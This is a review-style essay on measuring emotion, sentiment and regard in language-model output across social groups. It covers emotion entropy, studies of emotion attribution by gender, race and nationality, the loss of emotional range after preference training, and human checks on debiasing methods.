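
Levelling down is sometimes the right correction. If a model overpraises Danes but describes Libyans soberly and fairly, it should praise Danes less. Danes would lose nothing they had a claim to, and overpraising Libyans too would only make the text less accurate.

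A cap on negative regard suits only prompts that don't call for negative text, such as "The man worked as", which gives no reason to disparage anyone. The same cap would reward a model for praising fascism if it were applied to BOLD's prompts on that subject.

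## Emotion scores and emotional range

A sentiment score places every text on a single line from negative to positive, so it can't tell an angry text from a sad one. Suppose a model writes 100 texts about each of two groups, and a scorer gives every joyful text 0.8, every neutral one 0.5 and every angry or sad one 0.2:

| Texts about | Neutral | Joyful | Angry | Sad | Mean sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
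| Group A | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0.44 |
| Group B | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0.44 |

The two sets of sentiment scores are identical, so even the Wasserstein-1 distance is zero. Yet texts about A are three times as likely to be angry as texts about B, and a third as likely to be sad. The emotion gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares of each emotion. Here it is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2, so 20 of the 100 texts about one group would need a different emotion to match the other group.

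### Ways of scoring emotion

The most common kind of emotion score is a label that a classifier picks from a list for a text or sentence. One such list is the 28 labels of GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people marked for emotion. Other scorers give a separate number for each emotion. These numbers are often the classifier's confidence in each label, not the intensity of the emotion, so a lower number for joy can mean that the joy is harder to recognise rather than weaker.

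A third approach rates emotion on a few continuous scales. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, arousal is how excited or calm the person is, and dominance is how much in control the person feels. Anger and sadness both have low valence, but anger usually has higher arousal and dominance.

BOLD uses word norms, which are ratings of single words, for valence, arousal, dominance, joy, anger, sadness, fear and disgust. A program averages the norms of the words in a text. This takes little computation, and anyone can trace a score to the words that produced it, but "She was never angry" will still count towards anger unless the program handles negation.

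### Label entropy

With categories there is no standard deviation to measure range, so researchers can use entropy instead. If $p_k$ is the share of texts with emotion $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is zero if every text has the same label and highest if all labels are equally common. For group A in the example, the four terms are 0.53 for neutral, 0.46 for joy, 0.52 for anger and 0.33 for sadness, which add up to 1.85 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives 3.6, the effective number of equally common emotions.

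Now suppose a debiasing method turns 60 percent of the emotional texts about both groups into neutral ones:

| | Neutral | Joyful | Angry (A, B) | Sad (A, B) | Emotion gap | Entropy | Effective emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 20 | 30, 10 | 10, 30 | 0.20 | 1.85 bits | 3.6 |
| After | 76 | 8 | 12, 4 | 4, 12 | 0.08 | 1.15 bits | 2.2 |

After debiasing, the emotion gap is 60 percent smaller, but a text about A is still three times as likely to be angry as a text about B. Entropy also falls, which shows that the range of emotions has narrowed.

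Entropy does not depend on which emotions the labels stand for, so swapping the shares of "neutral" and "angry" leaves it unchanged. Like the total variance of sentiment scores, it also includes variation unrelated to the situation.

### Emotions by group

A model can attribute an emotion to a person, recognise one in a finished text, or write a text that expresses one. A model that is biased in one of these tasks isn't necessarily biased in the others, and most research on emotion and groups concerns the first two.

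Kadan, P. and colleagues (2023), in *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?*, studied emotion recognition by training detectors from four older models (BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5) and testing them on pairs of sentences that differed only in the group mentioned. One detector detected joy in "Men know how to drive" and fear in the same sentence about women. The models' training text may partly explain such differences. In a sample of the web pages used to train GPT-2, fear accounted for 36 percent of the emotions in sentences that mentioned Muslims, compared with 17 percent in those that mentioned Christians.

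To compare two groups, they took the share of each group's sentences that had a given label, divided the smaller share by the larger, and counted a ratio below 0.8 as bias. BERT's ratio for joy was 0.455 between Christians and Muslims. But there were only 104 sentences per religion, and BERT's three ratios for joy could come from as few as 11 sentences labeled joy for Christians, 7 for Jews and 5 for Muslims. If those are the real counts, the lowest ratio comes from a difference of six sentences, which could easily be chance.

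The evidence on attribution is much larger. Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, told five models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, to answer as a man or as a woman. The models then named the main emotion they would feel in each of 7,586 events that real people had described, such as a serious argument with a dear person. With three wordings of the instruction, this gave 113,790 answers per sex:

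| Answer | As a man | As a woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 | +6,131 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 | −3,749 |
| Either | 20,059 | 17,677 | +2,382 |

The difference in the last row, which is roughly what a sentiment score would capture, is less than half the difference in anger. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues argue that the distinction between anger and sadness matters because anger suggests someone who can act on a wrong, while sadness suggests helplessness. The largest Llama 2 model answered "anger" five times as often for men as for women. The emotions reported by men and women in the survey did not follow this pattern, so the models were not simply reproducing a real difference.

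These are old models, and the instructions encouraged stereotyped answers. One instruction was to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". A model that gives stereotyped answers under such instructions might still write about angry women and sad men in ordinary stories.

Similar differences appear in later models. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) tested four models with 110 nationalities and found that the emotions they attributed differed significantly by nationality. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o wrote short scenes that implied an emotion without naming it, and Llama 3.1 had to recognise the emotion while playing people from different groups. Llama 3.1 tended to read anger, fear and sadness as shame when playing an Asian person, and mistook 26.5 percent of all emotions for frustration when playing a physically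 disabled person. Sentiment scores would not show most of the confusion with shame, since all four emotions are negative.

### Truth labels on headlines

*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, October 2026) provides the most recent evidence and separates a change in tone from a change in the gap. GPT-5.4 mini, Nemotron 3 Nano, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted to news headlines by rating their simulated mood, anger, fear, confidence, sense of control and mental state as positive, neutral or negative. Each model saw each headline once on its own and once, in a separate conversation, with a label saying that fact-checkers had confirmed it as true or false.

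Labelling a false headline as false raised positive ratings from 15 to 68 percent and lowered negative ones from 57 to 13 percent when models had no assigned identity. GPT, Llama and Claude account for most of this change, while Nemotron's ratings changed less and its mood became more negative. Relief is a sensible reaction to learning that an alarming story is untrue, so the change in tone isn't a fault.

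The models then rated 300 false and 300 true headlines as 12 different people, who varied by race, sex and age. In 82 of the 84 statistically significant differences between Black and White identities, the Black identity's ratings were more negative. The median odds ratio was 0.68 without labels and 0.61 with them. At 0.61, if a White identity has a 50 percent chance of giving a rating above some level, a Black identity has a 38 percent chance. The difference was about as large on headlines that weren't about race, policing or immigration, so those topics can't explain it.

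As with the personality prompts, changing the tone did not reliably make treatment more equal. For GPT, labelling false headlines widened the racial gap in confidence from 0.14 to 0.59 points on a scale from 0 to 2. For Claude, most differences between identities became too small to measure, but only because nearly every rating was positive. After the labelling, 99.4 percent of its mental-state ratings were "mentally sharp".

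Llama's racial gap grew on four of the six dimensions when measured in odds, but shrank on fear, control and mental state when measured in points. The two measures can disagree because the same odds ratio corresponds to a smaller difference in points near the top of the scale. An odds ratio of 0.5 corresponds to 50 against 33 percent in the middle of the scale, but to 98 against 96 percent near the top. The same ceiling effect can shrink a sentiment gap when every text becomes more positive.

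AlDahoul and colleagues had the models give multiple-choice ratings in character. The results therefore show which feelings the models associate with a race, not how the models would write a news story about a Black or White person.

### Emotional range after preference training

Research on emotion in text that models write mostly compares it with human writing and leaves groups aside. The most detailed study is by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*. They cut off human short stories at four points and had OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, finish them. They used four versions of the model: before any tuning, after instruction tuning, after preference training (which rewards the kind of answer people prefer) and after a final round of training on tasks with checkable answers. A classifier then labelled every sentence. These are the percentages for stories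 from *The New Yorker*, with the entropy calculated from them:

| Emotion | Human | Untuned | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Anger and other conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Fear or anxiety | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness or loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
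| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Other | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.58 | 1.86 | 2.45 | 2.43 | 2.39 |

The fairest comparison is between the instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions, because both received the same instructions. Preference training cut surprise and curiosity by almost half and made neutral sentences more common. Entropy barely changed, because fear, sadness and warmth also became slightly more common. The untuned model has the lowest entropy, since nearly 80 percent of its sentences fall into two categories. Entropy is therefore best read alongside the share of sentences in each category.

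The untuned model is a poor baseline because it received only the story, without an instruction, and its sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 in the human text. Longer sentences are more likely to contain an emotional word, which may explain some of the model's very high share of conflict.

Li and colleagues also compared stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a public website. The combined share of surprise, curiosity and conflict differed by up to 17.8 percentage points between sources in the human endings, but by only 3.3 points in the final model's endings. This comparison is closer to what emotional range means here, because it shows that the model's tone depended much less on the story it was continuing than the human writers' tone did.

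The combined share for *New Yorker* stories also fell after tuning in three other model families, from 67.6 to 38.9 percent in Qwen2.5 32B, from 68.4 to 35.3 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 55.1 to 32.8 in Gemma 3 12B. Human writers were at 41 percent, fairly close to Qwen's tuned version, so a drop after tuning doesn't by itself show that a model is much less emotional than a person. OLMo's final version is the clearest case of a model that is less emotional than both human writers and its own version before tuning.

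The classifier correctly sorted only 66 percent of test sentences into four broad categories. Li and colleagues argue that its errors can hide a difference between human and model text but not create one. That is true only if the classifier makes the same errors on both kinds of text. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) found that emotion classifiers trained on human text did not work well on model text, and that those trained on model text did not work well on human text, so the exact size of the narrowing is uncertain.

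Models also fall short when asked for strong emotion. In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Hinge and colleagues (2025) told 12 open models to play people in particular moods, and the text was generally more positive and less excited than requested. In a second experiment, two copies of a model talked to each other in opposite moods. When one was cheerfully excited and the other furious, the two started about two points apart in valence. After 20 rounds, the difference had fallen to 0.4 points or less in three of four models.

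Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, measured emotional range as the slope of expressed emotion against requested emotion. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write with a requested valence and arousal, each between −1 and +1. For each one-point increase in the requested value, measured valence rose by only 0.26 and measured arousal by 0.13. The correlation between requested and measured valence was still 0.94, because a correlation doesn't change when all the scores shrink by the same factor. A debiasing study that reported only this correlation could miss a severe loss of emotional range.

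They trace the problem to preference training, in which the model writes several candidates and learns to favor the best one. The candidates were rarely emotional enough, and the most extreme valence in each set averaged only about 0.22. Asking for more extreme emotions and sampling more candidates at a higher temperature raised the slope for valence to 0.40. BiasFilter probably has a similar limit, since it also selects from what the model writes.

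A slope of 1 may also be unattainable because Kim and Khalid's scorer was trained on mostly neutral sentences and may seldom give an extreme score to any text, including human writing. Kim and Khalid confirmed the result with a second scorer, but it could have the same problem if it was trained on the same sentences.

Most other comparisons with human writing find that model-written text is more positive. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites work from 2024 in which model-written stories had uniformly high valence and low arousal. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters in model-written science fiction got along better than those in human-written stories.

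Editing is the exception. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised people's essays added emotional words, especially when they had no expert feedback to follow, while human editors typically changed the amount by less than 5 percent. Both results could be true if models shift text towards one moderately warm tone, which would add emotion to an argumentative essay and remove some from a tense short story.

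These experiments show that a tuned model may already have a narrow emotional range, so it is important to measure the range before debiasing as well as after. They are not evidence about debiasing itself, because preference training changes helpfulness, style and caution all at once, and none of the experiments compares a model with and without debiasing.

### Emotion labels before and after debiasing

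None of the debiasing results described so far show the emotions in generated text for each group before and after debiasing. The closest study is a workshop paper by Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, which tests how models attribute emotions to people. They took 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs and made versions about a man, a woman and a person of unstated gender. Models then chose the emotions the person was probably feeling from a list of 26.

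The researchers tried to debias Mistral 7B in several ways. Telling it to disregard gender bias made little difference. Showing it an example in which a man and a woman had the same emotions increased the number of emotions with significant gender differences from one to five. Training it on 100 other descriptions, each with the same emotions for all three versions, left no significant gender differences.

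| Mistral 7B | Emotions with a significant gap | Labels per description of a woman |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1 | 3.0 |
| Told to disregard bias | 1 | 3.2 |
| Given a matched example | 5 | 5.2 |
| Trained on matched descriptions | 0 | 20.9 |

The last column suggests a much less attractive explanation for the success. After training, the model gave the average person about 21 of the 26 emotions, and it never chose anger. Thirteen of the 26 are unpleasant, such as pain, fear and fatigue, so unless the model repeated itself, a person with 21 emotions must have at least eight unpleasant ones and at least eight others. The researchers had capped each answer at 64 tokens, which 21 emotions would roughly fill, so the model may have kept listing emotions until it reached the limit.

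If a model gives almost every emotion label to everyone, its labels can barely differ by gender. This is close to the constant output described earlier, except that the model gives nearly every label instead of always answering neutral. Training may also have reduced the influence of gender, but the results can't separate that effect from the model's loss of ability to tell emotions apart.

There was little bias to remove. With 26 tests at the 5 percent level, chance alone could produce one significant result. The test also treats the male and female versions as unrelated samples, although they describe the same scenes, which makes real differences harder to detect. Herbert and colleagues did not compare the trained model's answers with the emotions that human annotators had chosen for the photographs, which would have shown whether the model could still tell a happy person from a frightened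 one.

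## What human readers find

Nearly all the results so far come from programs that score text, and a program can misjudge a sentence in ways a person wouldn't. In four of the studies described earlier, people also read some of the text. These readers confirmed several of the automatic results, but in one case they noticed far more damage than the scores showed. Only one of the four studies used the readers' ratings to measure a gap between groups.

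### A group gap scored by people

Huang and colleagues had 19 people label 600 generated sentences, with two readers per sentence. For sentiment, the choices were negative, neutral, positive or a mixture of positive and negative. The researchers scored the first three as 0, 0.5 and 1, dropped any sentence that either reader called mixed, and averaged the two scores.

On 100 of the sentences, the sentiment scorers' rank correlation with the human labels was 0.79 for the trained classifier, 0.75 for Google's scorer and 0.67 for the word count. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. Dropping the mixed sentences probably raised all three figures, because those sentences are the hardest to score.

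People also labelled another 100 sentences for relevance. Their labels correlated at 0.72 with the similarity measure and at 0.63 with whether the text mentioned the group word, so readers would probably notice the loss of relevance that these measures showed after debiasing. The study doesn't confirm this directly, because it doesn't compare human relevance ratings of the base and debiased models.

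The readers often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 for sentiment and 0.45 for relevance. If two people would agree on 40 percent of sentences by chance, a kappa of 0.47 means they agreed on about 68 percent. No scorer can match such noisy labels perfectly, so correlations between 0.7 and 0.8 are fairly good.

The other 400 sentences tested debiasing itself. They came from the base model and from models trained with sentiment regularisation at λ = 100, the milder setting, with 50 sentences for each prompt and model. The Wasserstein-1 distances between the human scores were:

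| Prompts | Base model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a designer, and you" / "You are an accountant, and you" | 0.333 | 0.056 |
| "Libya is" / "Iceland is" | 0.291 | 0.155 |

Human readers also found smaller gaps. With only 50 sentences per prompt, a model with no bias would still show a gap of about 0.06 by chance, so the debiased model may have had no real gap left between designers and accountants. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the fall for occupations is about three standard errors, which is convincing, and the fall for countries is about one and a half, which is only suggestive.

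The improvement readers found is probably larger than is typical. At the same setting, the average gap measured by Google's scorer fell by 34 percent for occupations and 25 percent for countries, while the readers' gaps fell by 83 and 47 percent. Much of the small automatic gaps is due to chance, which debiasing can't remove. The researchers may also have picked pairs that looked especially unequal, and such pairs tend to look less extreme in a new sample even if nothing has changed. Extra training probably doesn't explain the improvement. According to a footnote in the published version, giving the base model the same amount of extra training without the penalty made no significant difference to its gaps or perplexity.

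Huang and colleagues don't give the average human score for each prompt, so it isn't clear whether the accountant texts became more positive or the designer texts less so. The gap could also have narrowed partly because some of the debiased texts were nonsense. The debiased model's sample sentence for designers was about hatching a lake, and a reader who had to rate its sentiment would probably choose neutral.

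### Fluency

Yang and colleagues asked three college students to rate 200 texts each from GPT-2, A-INLP and UDDIA, without telling them which model had produced each text. The students first took a two-hour course on biased language and had to pass a quiz. They rated fluency from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and were told to ignore sentences cut off by the length limit.

| Model | Fluency (readers) | Perplexity | LM score | Bias (readers) |
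|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.03 | 11.35 | 68.9 | 3.60 |
| A-INLP | 2.03 | 18.40 | 68.7 | 3.04 |
| UDDIA | 3.82 | 12.66 | 71.8 | 2.88 |

A-INLP lost two points of rated fluency, which is half the range of the scale. Its LM score barely changed, because that score measures whether a model can rank finished sentences sensibly, and A-INLP evidently could still do that while writing badly itself. Perplexity put the three models in the same order as the human ratings but understated the difference between the two methods. A-INLP raised perplexity about five times as much as UDDIA did, but lost almost ten times as much rated fluency.

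Readers in this study didn't rate Self-Debias, whose perplexity of 18.6 was almost the same as A-INLP's. Its text may not have been equally bad, because a given rise in perplexity doesn't always reduce fluency by the same amount. In a separate test on toxic language with a larger GPT-2, DExperts raised perplexity by 27 percent, more than twice UDDIA's increase in the table, but readers' fluency rating fell only from 3.86 to 3.71.

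The human evaluation of LIDAO is another case where perplexity and readers disagree. Liu and colleagues showed two annotators 420 pairs of texts, one written with UDDIA and the other with LIDAO or its extended version. The annotators chose the text that was better in fluency and friendliness together, or called it a tie. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model and task | Comparison | LIDAO version better | Tied | UDDIA better |
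|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sentiment | LIDAO | 16 | 40 | 14 |
| GPT-2, sentiment | Extended LIDAO | 25 | 21 | 24 |
| OPT, regard | LIDAO | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| OPT, regard | Extended LIDAO | 22 | 26 | 22 |
| Falcon, toxicity | LIDAO | 21 | 30 | 19 |
| Falcon, toxicity | Extended LIDAO | 20 | 31 | 19 |
| Total | | 129 | 170 | 121 |

A split of 129 wins to 121 is what one would expect from coin tosses, although Liu and colleagues take it as confirmation that their method, LIDAO, works better. In the regard task on OPT, LIDAO's perplexity was 42 and UDDIA's was 66, yet the annotators preferred LIDAO only 25 times to 23. Either the large difference in perplexity was hard to notice in texts of 20 tokens, or a difference in friendliness offset it. The annotators didn't compare either method with the original model, so their choices don't show whether debiasing made the text worse.

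### Stereotypes and regard

The three students were told to rate bias from 1 (most anti-stereotypical) to 5 (most stereotypical), so a neutral text would score about 3. The published table instead describes 1 as "most unbiased", which makes the ratings easy to misread. On the scale the students were given, A-INLP's 3.04 is the closest to neutral, and UDDIA's 2.88 is very slightly anti-stereotypical. An average near 3 could also come from a mixture of strongly stereotypical and strongly anti-stereotypical texts.

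A reversed stereotype can still be disrespectful. Text generated with UDDIA described a Black person as a plantation manager, which Yang and colleagues count as anti-stereotypical but still offensive.

Esiobu and colleagues used crowd workers to check their three methods on the largest GPT-2 and on BlenderBot 3. The workers judged at least 540 texts per model for regard and checked at least 500 others for stereotypes about any group. The table shows the percentage of texts with negative regard according to the classifier and according to the workers, and the percentage with stereotypes.

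| Model | Negative regard (classifier) | Negative regard (workers) | Stereotypes (workers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25.1 | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-2, instructions | 20.3 | 16 | 22 |
| GPT-2, Self-Debias | 18.5 | 13 | 23 |
| GPT-2, trigger phrase | 18.2 | 15 | 21 |
| BlenderBot 3 | 34.6 | 23 | 27 |
| BlenderBot 3, instructions | 20.0 | 13 | 24 |
| BlenderBot 3, Self-Debias | 33.1 | 20 | 24 |

The workers' ratings confirmed the improvement in regard. All three methods significantly reduced negative regard in GPT-2. In BlenderBot 3, instructions reduced it by about 40 percent according to both the classifier and the workers, while Self-Debias made little difference on either measure. The classifier detected more negative regard than the workers did in every row, but the same methods seemed to help on both measures.

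The results for stereotypes are much weaker. Self-Debias improved GPT-2's BiasScore on most sets of prompts, but the workers found stereotypes in 23 percent of texts both before and after. For BlenderBot 3, the two measures moved in opposite directions. On the prompts behind the texts that the workers read, Self-Debias raised the BiasScore from 64 to 71 percent, while the share of texts in which the workers found stereotypes fell from 27 to 24 percent.

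Neither change is large enough to mean much, although Esiobu and colleagues say the human ratings complicate their automatic findings. The published BiasScores for these prompts are multiples of one fourteenth, so the increase probably comes from a single group crossing the threshold. A difference between two of the workers' percentages has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a fall of three points could easily be chance. BiasScore and the workers' ratings also measure different things, so a model could write fewer stereotypes overall while more groups had a rate of negative text above the average.

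The workers saw no clear loss of fluency either. Instructions raised BlenderBot 3's perplexity from 11.0 to 14.4, but the share of texts that workers considered grammatical went from 27 to 29 percent and the share they considered coherent from 29 to 27 percent, both within sampling error. The perplexity figures and the ratings cover different texts, since the former come from continuations of Wikipedia passages and the latter from prompts about particular groups. The low shares suggest that the workers were strict, perhaps because they penalised unfinished sentences, which the students in the UDDIA study were told to ignore.

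### When the scorer is biased

A scorer's results can correlate well with human ratings and still be biased against a group. Suppose a scorer rates every text about one of two groups 0.02 too low. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.17, a correlation with human ratings of 0.750 would fall only to 0.749. But 0.02 is also the average gap between two occupations that Huang and colleagues measured in their news model before debiasing, so their check on 100 sentences couldn't rule out that the scorer had produced a good part of the gap.

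There was reason to worry about bias in the sentiment scorer, since a 2018 study by Kiritchenko and Mohammad had found racial and gender bias in a large collection of sentiment systems. Ruling out an error of 0.02 with human ratings would be expensive, because people would have to rate about 800 texts per group if the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2.

A constant scoring error can distort a comparison before and after debiasing, because some methods make a model mention the group less often. If a scorer gives lower scores to text containing the word "accountant", a model that stops using the word will appear less biased even if its tone hasn't changed. The strongest embedding regularisation made mentions of the group much rarer.

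The word count, whose list contains no occupations, showed about the same reduction, so negative scores for the occupation names themselves can't be the main explanation. But the word count agreed least with the readers, and it may count words like "crime" as negative even in a text that praises a sheriff.

Debiasing can also make text harder for the regard classifier to judge. For GPT-2's ordinary text, the classifier's scores for negative regard correlated at 0.43 with the crowd workers' labels. After Self-Debias, that correlation fell to 0.36, and the correlation for neutral regard fell from 0.28 to 0.13. Esiobu and colleagues suggest that Self-Debias may produce text that is difficult to label. One example described a white person as well known for playing the guitar while having Black friends.

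These correlations are low, but the classifier and the workers agreed on which methods reduced negative regard. Errors on single texts largely cancel in an average over hundreds of texts, unless they are mostly in the same direction. They may not cancel in a comparison between groups if the classifier makes different errors about different groups. The workers' regard ratings could have shown whether it does, but the study reports them only for all groups together.

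Human raters can miss bias too. Esiobu and colleagues warn that crowd workers may not recognise what harms a community they don't belong to, and that ratings from the United States may not apply elsewhere. The students who rated UDDIA had learned from a list of stereotypes, such as women as nurses and maids, and may have spotted those more easily than stereotypes not on the list.

### Positive text can still be unfair

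Even a perfect sentiment scorer would miss some unfair treatment. Liu and colleagues found that, of their three models before debiasing, Falcon had the highest average sentiment and the lowest regard:

| Model | Sentiment | Non-negative regard | Sentiment, with prompt | Non-negative regard, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| OPT | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
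| Falcon | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The first two columns of scores cover only texts whose continuation mentions a man or a woman. The last two also use the prompt to decide which sex a text is about, and in those columns Falcon no longer has the lowest regard. The reversal is therefore evidence that sentiment and regard can diverge, but not that Falcon is generally more disrespectful than GPT-2. The difference in regard between Falcon and OPT is also small enough to be noise.

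Praise can also be a stereotype. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model writes that a man was known as "an experienced doctor" and a woman as "a beautiful nurse". Both descriptions are positive, so the sentiment gap could be zero, even though the man is praised for his skill and the woman for her looks. A regard classifier might also miss the difference, because it only sorts descriptions into broad categories such as positive and negative. Finding it requires a person to compare the content of the praise, or a measure of which jobs and qualities the model assigns to each group.

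A method that makes every text more positive could even produce more stereotypes of this kind. If it replaced a dismissive sentence about a nurse with an admiring one about her beauty, sentiment might rise and the sentiment gap might narrow.

### When groups should be treated differently

A smaller gap may not be an improvement, even if the text is no worse, because equal treatment is sometimes the wrong goal. Esiobu and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that a model may need to treat some topics with extra care to avoid repeating painful stereotypes about a marginalised group.

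Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built a test around this objection, with eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of each set and the same in the other half. Four sets concern facts, such as US law or which of two countries has a higher percentage of Christians. The other four concern value judgments, such as whether it would be more harmful to assume that a man in a wheelchair couldn't follow a discussion or to assume the same about a man with a briefcase.

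The test has two scores. Let $N$ be the number of questions where the groups should be treated differently, $A$ the number of those that the model answers correctly, and $U$ the number of questions where it singles out a group but should have treated both alike:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{N} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + U}$$

A model that always answers that the groups are the same scores 0 on DiffAware. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the correct one whenever one exists, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware. Guessing scores about a third on both.

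GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b had nearly perfect scores on established fairness tests (at least 0.95) but rarely scored above 0.75 on either of the new measures. Adding one of four debiasing prompts to three of the larger models lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case. The effect was largest on questions of value, but some models also changed correct factual answers to wrong ones, such as from saying that women were overrepresented in an occupation to saying that neither sex was. Questions about asylum were the exception, possibly because the prompts made models less likely to deny asylum to both groups.

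This is good evidence that a general instruction to be fair can make a model ignore real differences. The result is less surprising given that one prompt says it is illegal to take any protected characteristic into account, so a model that ignores religion in a question about religious accommodation is following its instructions. The models date from 2024, and because they chose answers instead of writing text, the results don't show how such an instruction affects tone.

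Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite instruction, encouraging models to notice differences. DiffAware rose but CtxtAware fell, because the models also singled out groups when they shouldn't have. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, a follow-up from 2026, tests a prompt that has the model decide whether group membership matters before answering. A debiasing method for generated text could work similarly, equalising tone only where the group is irrelevant.

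Defenders of counterfactual tests can reply that the tests are meant for exactly those cases. Huang and colleagues' definition of fairness relies on someone else, perhaps a lawmaker or regulator, to specify which groups should get the same sentiment. The prompt "My friend is a baker, and we" gives no reason for a happier text than the same prompt about an accountant. Wang and colleagues don't reject such tests in general, since half of their questions also require equal treatment.

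They leave out open prompts such as "The woman worked as" because these don't specify whether the text should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. More than half of the 37 earlier benchmarks they reviewed have this problem.

How well the reply works therefore depends on the prompts. It works well for first names, since "Jake is good at" and "Molly is good at" give no reason for a difference in tone. It is much weaker for "Libya is" and "Iceland is", because an accurate sentence about a country that has been through a civil war will often be more negative. People scored the gap before and after debiasing for only two pairs of prompts, and the Libya and Iceland pair is one of them. Some of its original gap of 0.291 may have been accurate description. If so, removing the whole gap would have made the model worse.
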